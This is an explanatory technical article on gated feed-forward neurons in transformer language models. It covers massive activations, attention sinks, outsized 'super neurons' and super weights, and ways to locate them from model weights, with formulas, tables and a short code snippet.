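# Gated feed-forward neurons with very large weights in language models: how they select inputs and why a few dominate

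## The parts of a transformer layer and the discovery of massive activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers with the same design. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. In most current models these neurons are gated, meaning each one computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them.

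In an early layer of many models, a few gated neurons have far larger weights than their neighbours. They respond almost only to the first token and a handful of others. The values they add to the residual stream are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers noticed these values before they knew which neurons produced them.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), and the model looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model used in much of the research in this area, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

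Each part of a layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's original vector plus all earlier updates. A value that one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative, so one very large addition in an early layer can persist through most of the model.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, write a whole layer in two lines:

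$$h_l = x_l + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x_l))$$

$$x_{l+1} = h_l + \text{FFN}(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, $h_l$ is the stream after attention has added its output, and FFN is the feed-forward network. Norm rescales the copy of the stream that attention or the feed-forward network reads, but not the stream itself. This design, called pre-norm, does not limit how large an entry of the stream can grow.

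According to Raschka's survey of open models, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated in April 2026), most large models since GPT follow the pattern. He notes that OLMo 2 is an exception because it normalises the output of each part instead of the input, and that Gemma 3 normalises both. The more recent design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also departs from the pattern by widening the residual stream into several parallel copies.

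Tokens affect one another only through attention. Each layer has many attention heads, which run in parallel. For each token, a head computes scores for that token and all earlier ones. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. A causal mask excludes later tokens because, during training, they include the one the model has to predict.

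The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head and every layer. Later tokens can combine information from several positions. The mask also prevents later text from changing the residual stream at the first position. If every text opens with the same special start token, that position holds the same values at each layer in every text.

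### Normalisation

The rescaling step in most current models is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation. For a stream vector $x$ with $n$ entries,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \frac{w_j \, x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The $w_j$ are learned scales, one for each coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed this formula as a faster substitute for layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean. In their experiments, it performed comparably and reduced running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model.

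If every $w_j$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is ignored, the squared entries of the normalised vector sum to $n$, so its length is always $\sqrt{n}$, which is 64 in Llama-2-7B. Doubling the stream vector also doubles the divisor, which leaves the result unchanged. The feed-forward network therefore receives the direction of the stream vector but not its length, so a neuron's very large response must come from its weights or from how closely the input's direction matches them.

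The learned scales complicate this slightly, because they stretch some coordinates and shrink others before they reach the neurons. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, leave the scales out of their formula because multiplying them into the next weight matrix doesn't change the computation. It does change the norm of each neuron's weight vector, so a comparison of weight norms depends on whether the scales have been multiplied in first.

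### The gated feed-forward network

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced the feed-forward design that the field knows as SwiGLU. With $h$ now standing for the normalised vector, it is

$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. SiLU returns nearly $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and nearly zero when $z$ is large and negative. Writing the matrix products out as a sum makes the individual neurons visible:

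$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_j \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot h)\,(u_j \cdot h)\; d_j$$

Neuron $j$ consists of three vectors: its gate row $g_j$ (row $j$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$), its up row $u_j$ (row $j$ of $W_{\text{up}}$) and its down column $d_j$ (column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$). The neuron takes the dot product of each row with the input, applies SiLU to the gate row's result, and multiplies the two numbers. It then scales the down column by this product and adds it to the stream. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with a stream of 2,048 entries, has 8,192 such neurons in every layer. Some papers, including Li and colleagues', multiply from the other side, which swaps rows and columns but doesn't change the neuron.

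The older feed-forward network had two matrices, and each neuron had one reading row. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to offset the parameters added by the third matrix, and the gated version still predicted held-out text better. He measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. After the full training run, SwiGLU reached about 5.13 and the standard ReLU network about 5.35. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence".

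*Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Many of the largest models now replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. According to Raschka, DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each such layer and uses nine for each token.

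### From attention sinks to massive activations

An engineering problem gave the first clear sign that something unusual happens at the start of a text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted models to run on endless text while keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on a book rose to 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the meaning of the original tokens hardly mattered.

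Xiao and colleagues used the term "attention sink" for a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. They attributed this to softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one. Even when no token is relevant, the weight must go somewhere, and the first token is visible to every later one.

A year later, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at the residual stream itself in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They fed short sentences to Llama-2-7B and plotted every value in the stream at a middle layer. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values stood out, and the largest, about 2,000, was some 10,000 times the median. They called these values massive activations and loosely defined them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

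The positions were as striking as the sizes. In Llama-2-7B the massive activations always fell in the same two coordinates of the stream, numbers 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. A text with neither mark had two massive activations, both at the starting token. The same held for sequences of 4,096 tokens, and adding the special start token did not move them to other positions or coordinates. Other models had different coordinates and partly different tokens:

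| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1415, 2533 | starting token; first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2100, 4743 | starting token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | starting token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

Coordinates like these are called outlier dimensions. They differ from the "outlier features" already known from work on model compression, which are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten outlier features in Llama-2-7B, and neither 1415 nor 2533 was among them. It is also odd that the large values stay in fixed coordinates. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change a model's behaviour, so the arithmetic gives no coordinate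 a special role.

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel had already seen values of up to 3,000 in a few dimensions of GPT-2. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues showed the pattern across many models and tested whether the values matter.

The massive activations were close to constant across 100 sequences. The largest in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest in magnitude averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. A typical value in the same stream averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than its mean.

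In an ablation, a researcher sets a weight, neuron or activation to zero or another fixed value, then runs the model again to see what changes. In Llama-2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity. It also cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, about what guessing would give. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary activations did no harm, nor did setting the massive ones to their average values, which left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94 per cent.

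Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations work as biases, constants that the model needs but that carry no information about the text. The results of replacing them with their averages support this well, but the results of zeroing them are harder to interpret because of RMSNorm. Two values of 2,557 and −1,507 make the divisor for that token about 46, so an ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004 before the next layer uses it. Zeroing the two values also removes most of the divisor, which makes the token's other entries much larger after normalization. The collapse could come from the missing constants, the enlarged entries, or both.

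Papers on massive activations number layers differently. Sun, Chen and colleagues count from 1 and report that massive activations first appear in "layer 2". Li and colleagues count from 0 and call the same layer "layer 1". All layer numbers from here on count from 0. Sun, Canziani and colleagues number attention and feed-forward blocks separately, starting from 1, which gives Llama-2-7B 64 blocks. Their block 4 is the feed-forward part of layer 1.

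In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations are absent after layer 0, present at full size after layer 1, and nearly steady through layer 29. Sun, Chen and colleagues inferred from this sudden onset that the values do not build up gradually. They measured the residual stream only after each full layer, when the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network had both been added, and they did not identify the neurons responsible. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) still described the mechanism as poorly understood. By then, several groups had placed the origin in the feed-forward part of layer 1, and Li and colleagues had singled out neuron 7890 there by the size of its weights.

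## What one gated neuron computes

Neuron 7890 in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, like the other 11,007 neurons in its layer, outputs $\text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\,d$, where $g$ is its gate row, $u$ its up row and $d$ its down column. The neuron's activation is the number that multiplies $d$. The pre-activation $g\cdot h$ determines how far the gate opens, and the gate scales the up reading $u\cdot h$.

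Each dot product equals the length of the row, times the length of the input, times the cosine of the angle between them. Training fixes the length of the row, and RMSNorm fixes the length of the input if the learned scales are folded into the weight matrices, so only the cosine varies from token to token. The cosine is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the row, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a stream of 4,096 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/64, or ±0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is already a clear match.

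### From a shut gate to an open one

SiLU treats negative and positive pre-activations very differently:

| Pre-activation | −10 | −5 | −1.28 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | −0.0005 | −0.033 | −0.278 | 0 | 0.73 | 2.86 | 9.9995 |

When the gate's pre-activation is −10, the gate is nearly closed. Even if the up projection outputs 10, the activation is only about −0.005, so the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

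SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.278 at an input of about −1.28, then rises to cross zero at an input of zero. A slightly negative gate input therefore multiplies the up reading by a small negative number, reversing its sign. Very near zero, SiLU returns about half its input.

Once the pre-activation passes 5 or so, SiLU is close to the identity, and the activation is simply the product of the two dot products:

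$$(g\cdot h)(u\cdot h) = \|h\|^2\,\|g\|\,\|u\|\,\cos(g,h)\,\cos(u,h)$$

If the input's cosines with both of the neuron's input weight vectors double, the activation quadruples. Doubling the input's length would have the same effect, but RMSNorm prevents the length from doubling.

Most gates are closed at any given token, meaning that their pre-activation is zero or below. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found that this was true of between 62 and 83 per cent of gates in ten gated models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

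The older kind of neuron, found in GPT-2 and similar models, has one reading row $k$ and adds $\text{GELU}(k\cdot h)$ times its output column. It responds to a single direction, and its activation grows in proportion to the match rather than to the square of the match. GELU resembles SiLU and has a minimum of −0.170, so the neuron can add a large multiple of its output column but can subtract at most 0.170 times that column. A gated neuron can add or subtract large multiples because an open gate preserves the sign of the up reading.

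### The four sign combinations

The pre-activation and the up reading can each be positive or negative, so a gated neuron has four ways to respond, which may be unrelated. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that records how often each sign combination occurs for each neuron and shows the 16 passages that produce the strongest values in each combination. They ran it on OLMo-7B-0424, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, using 45,734 texts with a little over 20 million tokens.

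The worked example is neuron 9634 in layer 31, the model's last. Its down column points towards the direction that makes "again" the next token. Its gate row and up row both point away from that direction.

| Gate | Up | Effect on the stream | What neuron 9634 responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | adds the down column, possibly a lot | no clear pattern; the strongest case is on "door"; activations up to 3.48 |
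| + | − | subtracts the down column, possibly a lot | places where the next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later"; activations down to −5.12 |
| − | + | subtracts a little of the down column | no clear pattern |
| − | − | adds a little of the down column | places where "again" fits, such as after "once"; activations up to 1.58 |

In 67.7 per cent of cases the gate reading was positive and the up reading negative. Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two readings to have the same sign most of the time, because the two rows resemble each other. The mismatch could arise if most tokens share a component in a direction where the rows differ, but Gerstner and Schütze did not test this.

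The combination with both readings negative, which made up 17.34 per cent of cases, was the easiest to interpret. Here "again" is already a likely next token, and the neuron makes it more likely. The activations are small because they pass through the dip in SiLU, where the gate value is at most 0.278 in size, so an activation of 1.58 needs an up reading of at least 5.7 in size. A tool that kept only each neuron's largest activations would have missed these cases. They also make it unsafe to treat SiLU as a smoothed on–off switch that outputs zero whenever the gate is closed. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a small set of neurons that distinguish similar inputs in this negative range.

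The words "positive" and "negative" need care here because reversing the signs of both the up row and the down column leaves a neuron's output unchanged. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), the first paper on this neuron, reports a cosine of −0.72 between its gate and up rows, while the later paper describes the rows as highly similar. The two accounts agree once both signs are reversed. The sign of the pre-activation cannot be reversed in this way, because SiLU is not symmetric.

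### How the output direction relates to the input directions

A neuron's down column may point along one of its reading rows, against it, or somewhere unrelated. In the 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families on this basis, using the weights alone. They treated a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size was above 0.5, which is some thirty times the chance level for a stream of 4,096 entries. The sign of the cosine between gate row and down column carries no information, because of the sign reversal just described, so they used only its size. This gives six classes:

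| Cosine of up row and down column | Gate row also aligned with down column | Gate row not aligned with down column |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| in between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction and adds more of it. For example, neuron 4737 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B responds when the stream already points towards "review" as the next token, and pushes it further that way. A depletion neuron removes the direction it detects. In the conditional classes, the gate row detects something else. In the paper's example, the gate opens when a verb is likely to come next, while the up row and down column both represent "review". When the gate is open, the neuron amplifies any "review" component already present, whether positive or negative. A proportional-change neuron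 writes along its gate row's direction, and the up reading sets the amount and sign. In the last class, the neuron writes in a direction that neither row detects.

The mix of neuron types changes with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, which the paper treats as representative, a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal class, and the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 per cent of that quarter are conditional enrichment neurons. Late layers have few neurons outside the orthogonal class, and these are often proportional-change or depletion neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between up row and down column is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that neurons with positive cosines add related concepts to a token's representation and those with negative cosines remove what the prediction no longer needs, but they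 did not test this with ablations.

The classes are a convenience, since the cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary and the neurons don't form six separate clusters. Even neurons in the orthogonal class tend to lean towards the direction they read. The paper's case studies come from the last few layers, which the authors chose because neurons are easiest to interpret there. It matters more for outsized neurons that the first layer looks quite different from one model to the next, and that nearly every layer has outliers in all three cosines, whose behavior a median doesn't describe.

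Models with GELU neurons seem at first to differ from gated models, whose weights suggest that neurons in early and middle layers mostly reinforce their input. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained GELU models of three sizes on web text. In the largest, with 405 million parameters, 83.2 per cent of neurons wrote against the direction they responded to, thus opposing their input. At the start of training the share was half, as expected by chance. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, it was 98.5 per cent after training.

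Closed gates account for much of the difference. Suppose that something adds a small vector $r$ to a gated neuron's input. Through the up row alone, the neuron's output changes by

$$\text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot r)\;d$$

If $d$ points along $u$ and the gate is open, the neuron adds to $r$. If the gate is closed, SiLU is slightly negative and the neuron subtracts a small amount of $r$, so weights that look like enrichment act as depletion. One such neuron has little effect, but a layer has thousands of them. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that the more closely a neuron's down column aligns with its up row, the less often its gate is open.

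Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how much less a layer's feed-forward network writes along the previous layer's output because that output is present in its input. They called this reduction damping. In Llama-3.2-1B, damping was 0.497, about half the size of the previous layer's output. When they set the closed gates in that one feed-forward network to exactly zero, damping fell to −0.032. In all ten gated models, closed neurons whose down column points along their up row accounted for 71 to 140 per cent of the damping. The share can exceed 100 per cent because open neurons of the same kind have the opposite effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates, the damping came from active neurons with opposed weights, much as one would expect from Oh and colleagues' count.

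Models trained with this leakage come to depend on it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan kept training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually reducing the negative part of SiLU to zero. The model's loss ended up 0.165 nats higher, which raised its perplexity by about 18 per cent. Small models that never had the negative part reached the same loss as ordinary ones, but needed 8.7 billion training tokens instead of 5.7 billion.

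The main measurements show that an ordinary gated neuron still produces a small output when its gate is closed. None of this describes the outsized neurons directly, since the measurements leave out the first token and the five stream coordinates with the largest average contributions, where one would expect massive activations.

### Strong activations in ordinary neurons

Strong activations are rare in an ordinary neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, plotted the activations of a neuron in Gemma 3 4B and found a sharp peak at zero with long tails on both sides, so very large values are uncommon but occur far more often than they would under a bell curve. The gate was open for almost all of the strong activations, and their up readings were positive about as often as negative.

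The gate and up rows of most neurons are roughly at right angles. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they examined, and the cosines in Gerstner and Schütze agree. One might expect the strongest inputs to lie along the gate row, since the gate has to open first. They don't, because an input that lies exactly along the gate row has an up reading of zero when the rows are at right angles, and the product is then zero as well. The strongest inputs have to satisfy both rows. Some algebra makes the preferred directions explicit:

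$$(g\cdot h)(u\cdot h) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\big((u+g)\cdot h\big)^2 - \big((u-g)\cdot h\big)^2\Big]$$

For an input of fixed length and rows of equal length, the product is largest when $h$ points along $u+g$, and most negative when $h$ points along $u-g$ or its opposite. (Of those two, only $g-u$ opens the gate.) Shabalin and Piotrowski reach the same two axes through the gradient, the direction in which a small change of input raises the activation fastest. With the gate well open, the gradient is approximately

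$$(u\cdot h)\,g + (g\cdot h)\,u$$

and if the two readings are of similar size, it runs along $u+g$ for a positive up reading and along $u-g$ for a negative one. They tested the prediction on 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, keeping only high activations, and the average directions roughly matched. They therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation.

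This arrangement makes a neuron more selective. If the two rows were identical, inputs in half the space would open the gate and give a positive activation. When the rows are at right angles, both readings are positive in only a quarter of the space. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, because the two rows often detect the same concept in different ways. For example, both rows of neuron 9766 in OLMo-7B's layer 28 respond to signs that "well" comes next, and the strongest activation in their sample was on the "Oh" of "Oh, well".

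Perpendicular gate and up rows limit how strongly a neuron can respond. The product of an input's cosines with the two rows is at most 0.5, which it reaches when the input lies halfway between them and each cosine is about 0.71. If the rows were parallel, the product could reach 1, and the up reading would never be negative when the gate was open. Outsized neurons tend towards this parallel arrangement.

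A few strong activations account for much of a feed-forward network's contribution. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen strongest neurons at each token (Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 per layer) and trained a linear map to correct the result. The pruned model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, which are separately trained, sparser substitutes for the feed-forward network. Without the correction, the pruned version of Gemma 3 4B did badly, perhaps partly because of the model's extra normalisation step and partly because pruning removes many weak outputs. The scoring skipped the first two positions of every text, so these results too are weak evidence about neurons that respond mainly to the first token.

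### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The input has norm 64, as it would in Llama-2-7B if all learned scales were 1. Within each column, the three weight vectors have the same norm, and the gate and up rows have the same cosine with the input.

| | Ordinary neuron | Outsized neuron, matching input | Outsized neuron, other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of each weight vector | 1 | 3 | 3 |
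| Cosine of each row with the input | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| Pre-activation, and also up reading | 3.2 | 76.8 | −9.6 |
| SiLU of the pre-activation | 3.07 | 76.8 | −0.00065 |
| Activation | 9.8 | 5,898 | 0.006 |
| Length of the vector added to the stream | 9.8 | 17,695 | 0.019 |

The ordinary neuron is already responding fairly strongly. Its pre-activation is 3.2, whereas an input in a random direction typically produces one about as large as the norm of the gate row, which is 1 here.

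Each of the outsized neuron's three weight vectors is only three times as long, but with a matching input the neuron writes a vector about 1,800 times as long. The longer weights contribute a factor of $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$. The better match contributes $8 \times 8 = 64$, because the cosine is eight times larger for each of the two rows. The product is 1,728, and the remaining 4 per cent comes from SiLU, which slightly reduces a pre-activation of 3.2 but leaves one of 76.8 effectively unchanged.

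Increasing only the norms or only the cosines has a much smaller effect than increasing both. An outsized neuron with cosines of 0.05 would write a vector about 28 times as long as the ordinary neuron's, and an ordinary neuron with cosines of 0.4 would write one about 67 times as long. A GELU neuron has one row fewer, so the same changes in norm and cosine would multiply the length by $9 \times 8 = 72$ instead of 1,800.

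The last column shows that the larger weights that make the outsized neuron far stronger on a matching input also make its output smaller on a slightly mismatched one. With cosines of −0.05, an ordinary neuron has a pre-activation of −3.2, where SiLU is still noticeably different from zero, and writes a vector of length 0.40. The outsized neuron's longer gate row lowers the pre-activation to −9.6, where SiLU is almost zero, so its output is about twenty times smaller than the ordinary neuron's despite its larger up row and down column. At a cosine of 0.05, however, the outsized neuron writes a vector of length 276, so its output will be small on most tokens only if their pre-activations are below zero.

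The massive activations in Llama-2-7B would not require a cosine as high as 0.4. The model's two largest activations average 2,557 and −1,507, and together they form a vector of length about 2,970. A single neuron with norms of 3 could write that vector with cosines of roughly 0.16.

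## Finding outsized neurons from their weights

Training fixes a neuron's weights, so anyone with a copy of an open model can look for outsized neurons without giving the model any text. The simplest search measures the length, or norm, of each neuron's gate row, up row and down column. A vector's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$\|g_j\| = \sqrt{\sum_i g_{ji}^2}$$

Here $g_{ji}$ is the entry of neuron $j$'s gate row that multiplies coordinate $i$ of the input. The same formula gives $\|u_j\|$ and $\|d_j\|$. For layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, this gives three lists of 11,008 norms, and an outsized neuron appears as a value far above the rest of its list.

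### How far above the rest

Random initialisation produces almost no variation in these norms. When Li and colleagues trained small Llama-type models from scratch, they drew most of the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. A gate row with 4,096 entries drawn this way has a norm of about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. Because each norm sums over thousands of entries, the norms vary by only about 1 per cent between neurons, and the longest of 11,008 rows would be about 4 per cent longer than average. Training spreads the norms out, so a row twice as long as its neighbours owes the extra length to training.

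Li and colleagues plotted the gate norm and the up norm of every neuron in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B. A distinct subset had much larger norms than the rest in both plots. They called such neurons "super neurons" and gave neuron 7890 as their example.

They set no numerical cutoff. A practical substitute is to divide each norm by the layer's median and look for a gap near the top of the sorted list. The norms can be computed from the weights alone, but they chose which layer to examine by running the model on text. They had already seen the first token's stream vector grow suddenly at this depth, so they didn't have to search all 32 layers.

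### Folding in the normalisation scale

The rows stored in a model file leave out RMSNorm's learned scales $w_i$. If $\hat{x}$ is the stream vector after division by its root mean square, the pre-activation is

$$g_j \cdot h = \sum_i g_{ji}\, w_i\, \hat{x}_i$$

and the effective gate row has the entries $g_{ji} w_i$. The same holds for the up row.

Suppose two neurons have gate rows of norm 1, each with a single non-zero entry. If one reads a coordinate with a scale of 0.1 and the other reads a coordinate with a scale of 2, their effective norms differ by a factor of 20. The split between scale and row is also arbitrary, since multiplying one coordinate's scale by 10 and dividing the matching columns of the gate and up matrices by 10 changes the stored norms but not the model. Folding the scales into the rows before taking norms removes this ambiguity.

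In some models the correction is probably large. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examines Qwen3-4B, where the learned scales in the spike layer amplify the stream far more than those in any other layer. The first token already differs from the others when it leaves RMSNorm, and the feed-forward network then turns the difference into a massive activation. The scale vector therefore accounts for part of the strong response of the neurons in that layer, and a search of the raw rows would miss this part.

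Li and colleagues do not describe a folding step for Llama-2-7B. Folding could change the heights in their plots and perhaps the order of the neurons. Three other research groups also found neuron 7890 using different methods, so its place in the order is fairly secure.

### Why the up norm alone means little

The up row and the down column enter a neuron's output only as a product. For any number $c$ other than zero,

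$$\text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,\big((c\,u)\cdot h\big)\,\frac{d}{c} = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\,d$$

Multiplying the up row of any ordinary neuron by 100 and dividing its down column by 100 would put it at or near the top of the layer by up norm, but the model would compute exactly what it did before, apart from rounding error. The opposite rescaling would inflate the down norm in the same way. The product of the two norms, $\|u\|\,\|d\|$, stays the same for any rescaling factor $c$.

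No such exchange works exactly for the gate row, because SiLU doesn't scale in proportion to its input. Doubling a pre-activation of 1 more than doubles SiLU, from 0.73 to 1.76, while doubling a pre-activation of −1.28 moves SiLU closer to zero, from −0.278 to −0.18. The gate norm therefore also controls how sharply the neuron switches between closed and open. Once the gate is wide open, SiLU is nearly proportional to its input, so the three norms affect the size of the output only through their product $\|g\|\,\|u\|\,\|d\|$.

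For each neuron, then, a search should record the gate norm and the product of the up and down norms. In the Hugging Face library, which many researchers use to load open models, this takes a few lines:

```python
layer = model.model.layers[1]
s = layer.post_attention_layernorm.weight.float()
G = layer.mlp.gate_proj.weight.float() * s    # 11008 x 4096
U = layer.mlp.up_proj.weight.float() * s      # 11008 x 4096
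D = layer.mlp.down_proj.weight.float()        # 4096 x 11008

gate_norm = G.norm(dim=1)
up_down   = U.norm(dim=1) * D.norm(dim=0)
cosine    = (G * U).sum(dim=1) / (G.norm(dim=1) * U.norm(dim=1))
```

The variable `s` holds the learned scales of the RMSNorm in front of the feed-forward network. (Its name in the library refers to its place after attention.)

The last line adds a second clue, also from the weights alone: the angle between the gate and up rows. These rows are roughly at right angles in most neurons, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them highly collinear (cosine close to 1 or −1) in the neurons behind the massive activations in Llama-2-7B. The sign of the cosine doesn't matter, since setting $c=-1$ above reverses it. A neuron with a large gate norm, a large up–down product and nearly parallel rows is a much better candidate than one that stands out on a single measure.

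### How weight decay balances the up row and the down column

The up norm worked for Li and colleagues despite its weakness, probably because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as adding a penalty proportional to the sum of all squared weights. For a fixed product of the up and down norms, the penalty is smallest when the two norms are equal. An up row of norm 9 with a down column of norm 1 adds 82 to the sum, while two norms of 3 add 18 and give the neuron the same output.

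One can also follow the balance over time. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ doesn't change when $c$ changes, so its gradient satisfies $u\cdot\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial u = d\cdot\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial d$. Under gradient descent in very small steps with decay rate $\lambda$, those two terms cancel and leave

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}}{\mathrm{d}t}\big(\|u\|^2-\|d\|^2\big) = -2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2-\|d\|^2\big)$$

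Without decay the gap between the squared norms would stay where it started. With decay it shrinks exponentially.

The starting gap can be wide. Li and colleagues initialized the down matrix with smaller weights, dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2L}$ for a model with $L$ layers. In a model the size of Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers, the same rule would give down columns a norm of 0.16 and up rows a norm of 1.28. Their own runs lasted 40,000 steps, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.001. The decay over all steps adds up to about 2.2, which in the equation above would reduce the gap to $e^{-4.4}$, or about 1 per cent, of its initial size.

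That figure is optimistic. They trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for such models, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately. The two gradient terms therefore no longer cancel exactly, and the weights only tend towards balance. Decay also acts on the stored weights, so it balances the down column against the up row as it was before folding. Li and colleagues did not report down norms, so it is unclear how well balanced neuron 7890 is.

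### Locating super weights with one prompt

Other researchers have found the same neurons by running the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, were looking for something smaller than a neuron: a single entry of the down matrix whose removal severely damages the model. Their procedure has five steps, shown here for the original Llama-7B:

1. Run the model on one prompt. In each layer, record the largest value that enters the down matrix, which is the largest neuron activation, and the largest value that leaves it.
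2. Find the layer where both values jump. In Llama-7B this is layer 2.
3. Note where the two peaks lie. The input peak is at neuron 7003 and the output peak at stream coordinate 3968.
4. Take the entry of the down matrix that connects them, [3968, 7003], as the super weight.
5. Set that entry to zero and repeat, until the very large activations have mostly gone.

The fourth step works because each output coordinate $k$ is a sum $\sum_j a_j d_{kj}$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $d_{kj}$ is entry $k$ of its down column. If one activation and the matching entry are both far larger than the others, their product dominates the sum. In Llama-7B, zeroing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75 per cent, so other weights supplied the rest.

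Yu and colleagues published the coordinates they found. According to the summary by Apple, where most of the team worked, the layer numbers and indices apply directly to the models on Hugging Face. Each pairing of a coordinate and a neuron in the same row below is one super weight, so [2533, 7890] is the entry at coordinate 2533 of neuron 7890's down column.

| Model | Stream coordinates | Neurons |
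|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 3968 | 7003 (layer 2) |
| Llama-13B | 2231 | 2278 and 6939 (layer 2) |
| Llama-30B | 5633 | 12817 and 17439 (layer 3), 14386 (layer 10) |
| Llama-2-7B | 2533 | 7890 (layer 1) |
| Llama-2-13B | 4743 | 7678 (layer 3) |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 2070 | 7310 (layer 1) |
| OLMo-1B (0724) | 1764 | 1710 and 8041 (layer 1) |
| OLMo-7B (0724) | 269 | 7467 (layer 1), 8275 (layer 2), 453 (layer 7), 2300 (layer 24) |
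| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 808 (layer 2), 2723 (layer 4) |

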